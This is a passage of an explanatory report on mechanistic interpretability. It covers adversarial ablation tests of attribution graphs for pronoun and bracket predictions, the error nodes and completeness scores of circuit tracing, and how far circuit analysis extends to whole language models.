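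Many of the 205 subcomponents at a token serve predictions other than the one a researcher wants to explain. To study one prediction, the team kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importance values that only had to preserve that prediction. They ran the search once with the ordinary test, which turns off everything unimportant, and once with stochastic and adversarial ablation. Each search produced an attribution graph whose nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens.

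One prompt was "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Another was "The prince lost his crown", where "his" gets 0.512. The table gives the probability of the right pronoun:

| Graph | Full model | Everything else off | Stochastic ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 6 subcomponents | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
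| "her", 150 subcomponents | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", 160 subcomponents | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. The first carries the information that the princess is female. Two of its subcomponents, in the first layer's MLP block, respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer move the information to "lost". The second pathway consists of two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP block, which respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it. Both pathways also have the strongest direct effects on "her" in the large graph. When the team ablated the last subcomponent of the first pathway in the full model, the top prediction changed to "his".

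The small graph succeeds by the usual standard because it is sufficient for the prediction. It also works on a prompt the team did not use to find it. With everything else turned off, the same six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895 in "The lady lost her crown". But adversarial ablation shows that the prediction also depends on parts outside the graph. Stochastic ablation is too weak a test to find them. When the team pruned with stochastic ablation alone, it got a graph of 14 subcomponents, and the probability of the predicted word again fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose the ablations.

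The paper's explanation is that the six subcomponents promote "her" but can't suppress the pathways that promote other words. The ordinary test switches off those pathways along with the parts that suppress them, so nothing seems to be missing. This would also explain why the small graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

The graph with 150 subcomponents withstands adversarial ablation better but is still incomplete. The ablation reduces the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 and of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383, although the adversary took only four optimisation steps. Pruning selected only for a high probability of the right pronoun, so neither graph for "her" had to reproduce the 41% that the full model gives to other words. The researchers traced only the strongest pathways in the large graphs, and they describe their analysis as "far from a complete account"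 of the computation.

Of the 150 subcomponents in the large graph for "her", 95 are also in the large graph for "his" at the same tokens. These include the verb pathway but not the pathway that carries the princess's gender. Pruning the prince prompt with the ordinary test again left six subcomponents. When the team ran only those six on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman, which the small graph for "her" would not show.

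The small graph for "her" has 4% as many subcomponents as the large one. A token uses 205 subcomponents on average, so the three tokens of "The princess lost" would use about 600. The small graph contains roughly 1% of these, and the large one about a quarter. These shares count all subcomponents equally, although some have much larger effects than others.

### How the model closes an angle bracket

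The second case study uses the prompt "< u , v >". After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning with the ordinary test left 14 subcomponents, which predict ">" correctly when everything else is off and fail completely under adversarial ablation. Pruning with an adversary left 158, most of which appear to specialise in closing brackets or similar marks. The main pathway in the large graph has four steps:

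1. MLP subcomponents in layer 0 process the opening bracket.
2. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the bracket to "v". Some of the subcomponents involved attend to recent tokens of any kind, and others attend to punctuation and formatting.
3. Attention in layer 2 uses this information to look for an opening mark and copies what kind of mark it is.
4. MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 raise the logit of ">".

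The team checked these steps by ablating subcomponents of the graph in the full model and leaving everything else on:

| Subcomponents ablated in the full model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at "v" | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |
| Strongest MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
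| Strongest MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

With the layer 2 attention outputs ablated, the model still predicted some kind of bracket. The probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. This supports the idea that layer 2 supplies information about which kind of bracket to predict. The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent that seems to keep activations at their normal size. Ablating it ruins the prediction, but probably not because it carries information about brackets.

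Layer 1 provides the clearest evidence that the ordinary test can mislead. The main pathway in the graph with 14 subcomponents runs from the opening bracket through the layer 0 MLP block to the attention in layer 2, and skips the attention in layer 1. Yet without the layer 1 outputs, the full model gives ">" a probability of only 0.015. The team also removed these outputs from the graph with 158 subcomponents. With everything outside the graph off, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000, but under adversarial ablation it fell to 0.021. The full-model result came from an ordinary ablation, so the evidence for including layer 1 doesn't come only from the adversarial test.

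Parts of the large graph remain unexplained. For example, one of the five layer 1 outputs is active in short stretches of text that seem to lie between two marks, but the researchers could not work out which marks. They also give no figure for the intact graph's performance under adversarial ablation, so it is unclear whether its performance drops as much as that of the pronoun graphs.

A less confident prediction doesn't need fewer parts. After "u", the model already assigns a probability of 0.119 to closing the bracket, and the graph for that prediction has 162 subcomponents.

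### How strong should the adversary be?

One objection to these results is that a strong enough adversary can break any account, so failing the test proves little. The team's measurements of its own decomposition give the objection some force. For these, it ran the model on 128 passages of text and let the adversary ablate any subcomponent that the importance network had marked as unimportant. The table shows how far the output moved from the original, measured by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

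| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

If the original model is certain of a token, a divergence of d means the ablated model gives that token a probability of e^(−d). A divergence of 0.83 corresponds to a probability of 0.44, and 3.84 corresponds to 0.02. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps or more, the ablated model does much worse than that.

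The researchers reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a model with superposition, mechanisms unrelated to a prompt still add a little interference. Suppose 1,000 such parts each shift the lead by 0.01, half up and half down. Together they cancel, and ablating a random half typically shifts the lead by less than 0.2. But an adversary that ablates only the 500 that raise the lead lowers it by 5. An account that included all 1,000 parts would pass the test, but it would be much longer and hardly more informative.

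They suggest a practical standard instead, by which an account is robust enough if it still holds under the ablations that people are likely to make when they study or edit the model, on the inputs they care about. By this standard, a short account that omits the interference is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". They say they don't know how robust explanations must be to be combined reliably.

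Interference is a good reason not to demand complete robustness, but it may not explain all of the failures in the table. The adversary had to use the same values of r for all 128 passages, so it couldn't tailor them to the accidental interference in a single passage. Ablations that do damage across many passages are more likely to reveal real mistakes in the importance values. The researchers also say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that a much more robust one is probably achievable.

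The objection therefore applies more to the exact size of the large graphs than to the failure of the small ones. The princess prompt would probably have needed more than 150 subcomponents against a stronger adversary and fewer against a weaker one, so 150 is not the true size of the computation. But a four-step adversary was enough to break the six-subcomponent graph, while the 150-subcomponent graph kept most of the prediction against the same kind of adversary.

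### Circuit tracing and its error terms

Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind the graph for 36 + 59, tries to account for all the activity on a prompt and records the part it can't explain, instead of pruning until the answer gets worse. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A computation that the model repeats over several layers can then appear as one feature instead of a chain of similar ones.

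Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. Because errors add up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues instead explain each prompt with its own local replacement model. This model fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run on the prompt, and adds error nodes to correct the features' output at each layer and token. If one coordinate of the real MLP output is 3.0 and the features give 2.4, the error node supplies the missing 0.6.

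The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the model does. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, and the graph doesn't explain what it represents.

In some cases the error nodes hide the part of the computation that the researchers want to trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

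The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, because the method holds those patterns fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, without showing that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". This is the main step in the computation, and earlier work on attention heads had already explained it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". Anthropic's later extension to attention addresses this problem.

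A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are off. The graph for a single prompt would not have shown this, and the researchers discovered it by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

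### What the completeness scores measure

Error nodes make it possible to estimate how much of a graph is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every connection's strength and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled strengths, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

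The first term counts direct connections, the second counts two-step paths, and so on. A node's influence on the final logits determines its importance in the graph.

Two scores then compare the influence of features and prompt tokens with that of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a prompt token and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the unexplained shares accumulate along the path.

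For one example prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths could explain this difference, and in the graphs for another prompt, the average path was indeed longer with ordinary transcoders, at 3.7 steps instead of 2.3.

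Pruning lowers the scores further, since the influence of removed nodes then counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for a prompt with an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing almost nine-tenths of the nodes, from 236 to 27, reduces completeness by a third. The most influential nodes therefore account for a large share of completeness, and many nodes with small effects account for the rest.

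Using absolute values avoids the mistake in the cancellation example. If A, B and C connected directly to the output with strengths of 2, 5 and −5, their shares of its input would be 2/12, 5/12 and 5/12, so pruning would keep B and C before A. But the completeness score is a share of influence within the local replacement model, where attention patterns are fixed and inactive features are absent. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the model's computation.

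The local replacement model may also work differently from the original, so the researchers compared the two. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to activations in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

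Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared circuit tracing with an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 small predicts an end year later than the starting year. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the model's tokens 59% of the time, and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". As expected, several features in the graph promote later years, but they behave differently from the neurons in the earlier analysis. Those neurons adjust which years they promote to the starting year. The most influential feature for the ending "18" promotes roughly the same late years whatever the starting year is, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14. The comparison covers only each feature's direct effect on the output,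 so several features together may still behave more like the neurons.

### How much Anthropic says its graphs explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By their own judgement, the resulting graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these successful cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, but they don't estimate that fraction.

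The published diagrams also explain less than the pruned graphs, which often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make a readable diagram, the researchers select the nodes they find most interesting and group similar features by hand. They leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the diagrams are sufficient for the model's answer.

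## How much of a whole model do circuits for single tasks explain?

How much of a model a circuit explains depends on whether coverage means a share of the model's parts, the connections between them, its predictions or its predictive performance. The same circuit can cover a large share of one of these and almost none of another.

### Counting one circuit in different ways

The circuit that Ji and colleagues found for closing brackets in Pythia-1B is a convenient example because they list all its components. It has 26 of the model's 144 components, or 18%, but other ways of counting give very different figures:

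| Share of | In the circuit | In the model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Attention heads | 16 | 128 | 12.5% |
| MLP blocks | 10 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Weights in the components | 176 head-sized units | 384 head-sized units | 46% |
| Connections between components | at most 281 | 9,720 | at most 2.9% |
| Predictions of the next token (hypothetical) | – | – | 0.9% |

The circuit has a much larger share of the weights than of the components because one MLP block in Pythia-1B has as many weights as 16 heads. The circuit's 10 MLP blocks and 16 heads together have as many weights as 176 heads, while the model's 16 MLP blocks and 128 heads have as many as 384. The share of connections is small because each component in Ji and colleagues' graph connects to every component in every later layer. Only 281 of these connections run between two components of the circuit, and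 some of those may not matter for brackets.

The last row is based on invented figures. If closing brackets made up 1% of the tokens in ordinary text, and the circuit explained 90% of the model's predictions of them, it would explain 0.9% of all predictions. The 90% is probably too high, because the directions the team interpreted preserved only about three-quarters of the logit difference, and that was on artificial strings of brackets.

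A circuit can contain nearly half the weights and explain less than 1% of predictions because the same weights also contribute to many other predictions. For example, the MLP block in layer 0 processes every token of every text, and handling brackets is a tiny part of that work. The share of a model's parts in a circuit therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's computation researchers can explain.

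### Measuring what an explanation loses

Researchers have measured coverage of predictive performance for methods that split up a whole model. They replace the model with the version that their method describes, run it on ordinary text and compare the loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the original model has a loss of 2.71, and the version with the fewest subcomponents switched on has a loss of 3.02. The rise looks small. It means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token falls from 6.7% to 4.9%.

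But loss falls slowly as models improve, so a small rise can undo a lot of progress. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For the six smallest models it followed the rule

loss ∝ N^(−0.083)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding. By this rule, doubling the size of a model lowers its loss by only 5.6%. A rise from 2.71 to 3.02 is what one would expect from making a model 3.7 times smaller.

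"Pretraining compute recovered" expresses such a rise in terms of the model's own training. It is the share of the training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the explained version. If the original model's loss was 3.02 after 8% of its training, an explained version with a loss of 3.02 scores 8%. Goodfire reports these results for its 67-million-parameter model:

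| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on, without the remainder term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Stochastic ablation of unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
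| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is for a version that simplifies nothing, since it keeps every subcomponent on and leaves out only the small remainder term. Omitting that term raises the loss by only 0.01, but this is equivalent to losing 18% of the training computation, because late training improves the loss so slowly. Under stochastic ablation, the unimportant subcomponents still contribute something. The last four rows, which recover 8 to 12%, are closest to an explanation that a person could study, because they rely on the few subcomponents that the method marks as important for each token.

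Few other teams report this measure. The paper cites one earlier result, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder recovered 10% on this measure. Goodfire's method does about as well while replacing nearly all of the weight matrices in a different model. But the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is loose.

These scores are for decompositions of whole models, not for task circuits. A circuit for brackets, run on ordinary text with everything else ablated, would presumably score close to zero, because it can't predict most words. A decomposition can also score well without anyone understanding its parts. Goodfire's researchers have traced in detail only some of the nearly 10,000 live subcomponents in their decomposition. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities, so a score of 8% doesn't mean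 the explained version can do what the original could do at that point in training.

### What the experiments exclude

A circuit leaves out much of a model's computation because of how researchers design the experiment. Patching between matched prompts can't detect the parts of the model that process what both prompts share, which usually includes their grammar, topic and format.

A metric that compares two answers also misses parts of the model that raise both equally. Suppose some parts add 6 to the logit of every closing bracket, while others add 2 to the logit of only the correct one. The logit difference between the correct bracket and a wrong closing bracket is 2 with or without the first group. Yet without that group, the model might predict an opening bracket or an ordinary word.

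Ji and colleagues selected their circuit's components by the logit difference between two closing brackets, a decision the model usually gets right. But 77% of the model's errors are opening brackets, which this metric doesn't measure.

Researchers also choose tasks that are easy to study. Ji and colleagues needed a task with a known algorithm and an exact value for every intermediate step, so they chose one they call "simple by design". In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recommend tasks that a model does consistently well, since these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. They also recommend tasks with answers that are easy to check.

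This is sensible advice for finding mechanisms, but it makes the published circuits a biased sample. In Michaud and colleagues' measurements, tokens the model predicts almost perfectly are by far the most common but contribute little to the average loss. Most of the loss comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the right token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024. Circuit studies rarely examine such predictions. A clear circuit for closing a quotation mark is weak evidence that equally clear circuits exist for choosing the next word in a news story.

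### What it takes to explain one skill

Gurnee and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines gives an idea of the work it takes to explain one skill. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a newline comes wherever the next word would not fit. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without character counts.

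In one of the study's prompts, lines can have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the likely continuation, "aluminum" with a space before it and a full stop after it, needs 10 more. That would make 52, so the model should predict a newline. The researchers traced four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line has. Roughly speaking, a head multiplies the number of tokens since the last newline by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.
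2. A partly different set of heads estimates the line width from the distance between earlier newlines.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers to estimate how much room is left. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different ranges can tell these cases apart.
4. Late features compare the remaining room with the length of the likely next word and raise or lower the logit of the newline.

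The evidence for the count is strong. The model represents it as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. When the researchers moved the activations to the position for a different count, the model changed its prediction about breaking the line. Ablating these dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline.

The explanation still has many gaps. The team says it did not study, among other things, how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it adapts when the width changes partway through a document, or what it does when the plausible next words have different lengths. The team also largely takes the choice of the next word as given. The graph has a feature that promotes "aluminum", but the detailed analysis covers the counting, not how the model arrives at the word. The researchers think some complexity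 is missing even from their account of the last step, because a simple rule based on its geometry ranked a place with a newline above a place without one only 91% of the time.

In a wider range of text, the team found that some of the heads that count characters also attend to "@@", a marker in git diffs, which list changes to code. A line count in a diff might sensibly start from this marker instead of from the previous newline. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. The team then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Studying these heads only in prose would have given no reason to expect these effects.

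Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that neurons have the same problem. Unlike general-purpose components, which appear in the circuits for many tasks, a component with several specialised roles may look specific to one task until researchers test it on text that involves its other roles. Counting a component as explained after studying only one of its roles therefore overstates how much of the model has been explained.

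This work takes expert time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one of its circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, estimates about a day for many circuits in weight-sparse models, which are built to be easy to read. Ji and colleagues note that researchers assemble accounts of circuits by hand, for one task and one stage of training at a time.

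Experts can also spend that time looking for the wrong thing. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with probes and patching, and made little progress because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for by using features. Describing the count as a curve then simplified the explanation, but they call this approach "expensive in researcher time" and expect it to be harder for concepts less clear-cut than a number.

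### How many skills there are to explain

If a model had only a few dozen skills, researchers could study them one by one. Michaud and colleagues tried to list the skills of the smallest Pythia model they studied. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how each weight should change to improve that prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because the predictions of those tokens probably depend on the same weights.

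Many of the groups made sense. One contained numbered sequences in which the model has to give the next number, and another contained newlines in text with a fixed line width. The researchers told the algorithm to make 400 groups, and they also tried other numbers because they had no way to know the right one in advance. Papers often mistakenly report 400 as the number of skills that this analysis found.

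*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clustered tokens without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. For 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, it estimated how each attention head in Pythia-14M would respond if a given token were slightly more common in its context. Tokens with similar patterns of response formed 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, while "will", "must" and "should" are in the same cluster when they follow a subject. Another cluster consists of newlines in text with limited line length. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their examples.

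The 510 clusters are not a complete list either. The algorithm discards the dense middle of the data, where tokens don't separate into groups, and keeps the well-separated clusters around it. Larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave only 241 to 358 clusters, though they probably don't have fewer skills. The researchers suggest that their estimates are harder to make in larger models, and that a model that responds to more patterns may have less distinct clusters.

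Michaud and colleagues' theory offers another way to estimate the number. It assumes that a few skills are useful very often and many are useful rarely, and that the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most common skill is proportional to

k^(−s)

The theory links s to the rule for loss and model size, which gives s = 1.083. The sizes of the token groups gave about 1.24 instead, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Putting each value into the formula gives very different totals:

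| Value of s | Skills needed for half of all predictions | Skills needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.083, from the loss | about 2,400 | about 600 billion |
| 1.24, from the groups | 10 | about 8,400 |

No real model has 600 billion separate skills. The formula describes an endless list of skills, but any model learns only the first part of it, and this calculation assumes that each prediction depends on just one skill. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the number of skills that matter is in the thousands or vastly higher. Studying 8,400 skills at one day each would take one person about 35 working years, which a large team could manage. But the line-break study suggests that a skill would take longer than a day, and later skills on the list add less and less coverage.

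The assumption of one skill per prediction is probably wrong too. If a prediction depended on one skill, its loss should drop suddenly at the model size where that skill first appears. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but for most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. They take this as a sign that several skills contribute to most predictions, but acknowledge that learning may not divide into separate skills at all. If several skills do contribute, explaining one of them only partly explains each prediction that uses it.

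### The lack of an agreed figure

There seems to be no agreed figure for how much of a whole language model researchers can explain. A web search turned up only one number, from Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, which puts it at less than 5% of the computations in the most advanced models. The page gives no measurement, source or method for counting computations, so the figure is at best an informed guess.

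A better search might find more figures, but they would still depend on how strict the test is. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. It says that all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers have devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress.

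## Can circuit analysis be extended to a whole model, and is a partial account enough?

Explaining a model one skill at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for methods that need less manual work or don't start from a chosen task. So far, these methods either work on small models or leave most of a large one unexplained.

### Finding circuits in larger models

Automated searches can find circuits in models much larger than GPT-2 small. In 2024 Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues applied to CodeLlama-13B a method that learns an on-off switch for every edge, Edge Pruning. They found two circuits for the same task, one for prompts that give instructions and one for prompts that give examples. Each had less than 0.04% of the model's edges and matched the full model's performance.

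A list of edges still has to be interpreted, which is harder to automate. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay critical of the field, describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers needed months of intensive work to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, gives reasons to expect more difficulty in models this large or larger. These models have more possible combinations of parts across layers, they may hold more features in superposition, and each output may depend on more heads.

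Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more than size. In standard attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, which have the standard kind. The table shows how many of the most important heads Venkatesh had to ablate to do 80% damage to each task:

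| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M can't do the repeated-sequence task, and the paper gives both 1 and 8 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts.)

Most leading models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so Venkatesh suggests they may be easier to study than people assume. However, the ablations measure how easily a task breaks, not how many parts carry it out. Ablating one shared set of values in these Qwen models disrupts six or seven query heads at once, so it isn't comparable to one ablation in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive heads for both names and facts are in layer 0, and ablating them could disrupt almost anything the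 model does later. Venkatesh ablated a head in a middle layer as a control, but testing the model on an unrelated task would have been more informative.

The models also did the indirect object task poorly. Their logit differences were between 0.29 and 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study, so the right name was at most four times as probable as the wrong one. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and tokens as well as in attention. The result is a good reason to compare matched models with and without grouped-query attention, but it doesn't yet show that large models have simple circuits.

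### The models studied and the models in use

According to AI Frontiers in 2025, the weights of advanced models take up terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, one terabyte holds 500 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest model Venkatesh studied and about 7,500 times as many as the 67-million-parameter model that Goodfire split into subcomponents. Anthropic has produced attribution graphs for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model dates from 2024 and each graph explains one prompt.

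Many recent models also have a different design, called mixture-of-experts, in which each layer has many separate MLP blocks (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a first look at two such models, Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, which uses 10 of 512 experts per token, and Qwen3.5-A3B-Base, which uses 8 of 256. The researchers made attribution graphs of neurons for 23 short prompts, including code, arithmetic and factual questions, and inspected a few of the graphs by hand.

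Some experts influenced the output much more than others. The graphs also suggested that a feature often consists of a few neurons within one expert. If so, the experts are somewhat specialized, but single neurons still serve several purposes. In five late layers, pruning removed every node that belonged to a routed expert. The researchers don't know whether those experts matter little or the graphs fail to capture what they do.

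Small models could still help if large ones work in similar ways. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* suggests that they sometimes can, because it found circuits that followed similar algorithms in Pythia models of different sizes. But those models all belong to one family and were trained on the same data. An algorithm shared by a small and a medium-sized Pythia model may not appear in a mixture-of-experts model trained to write software.

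### Labelling weights instead of tasks

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe single weights across the full range of a model's training text. They limited the descriptions to when a weight matters, which they could test automatically.

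They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then used those passages to write up to 100 candidate descriptions as short pieces of Python code. The best description for one weight was that the current word is "import" or "from".

To score a description, they ablated the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied:

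recovery = 1 − (rise in loss that remains) / (rise in loss with the weight ablated everywhere)

They also calculated the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the description did *not* apply. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse. If ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, here 0.8, and the pass mark was 0.75. Descriptions that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count, because otherwise a description like "always" would do well on recovery.

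The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest test, which required a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
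| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives ranges of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results of the test on one new sample. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the contrast clearer, since almost nothing in the dense models passes.

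Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count weights that are exactly zero. About 99% of the weights in the code model are zero, so the claim would be nearly true even if nobody could explain any of the others. The 15% figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is explained, because the team sampled only MLP weights and counted each one equally, regardless of its effect on the loss.

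Knowing when a weight matters is also much less than knowing what it computes. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the method gave its nine input weights separate labels, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. These labels are more detailed than "detects numbers", but they don't explain what later layers do with the result. Most descriptions cover one to three neighbouring tokens, and none involves tracking a state such as being inside an open string. Weights with roles like that would fail the test even if they had a simple explanation, so the true share of explainable weights could be higher.

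Changing the language model that writes the descriptions also altered the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Better language models may therefore be able to label more weights. The larger obstacle is that the method works on sparse models, while nearly all models in use are dense.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to get around this obstacle by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They put a *bridge* before every attention layer and MLP block. One half of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for giving nearly the same output as the dense model.

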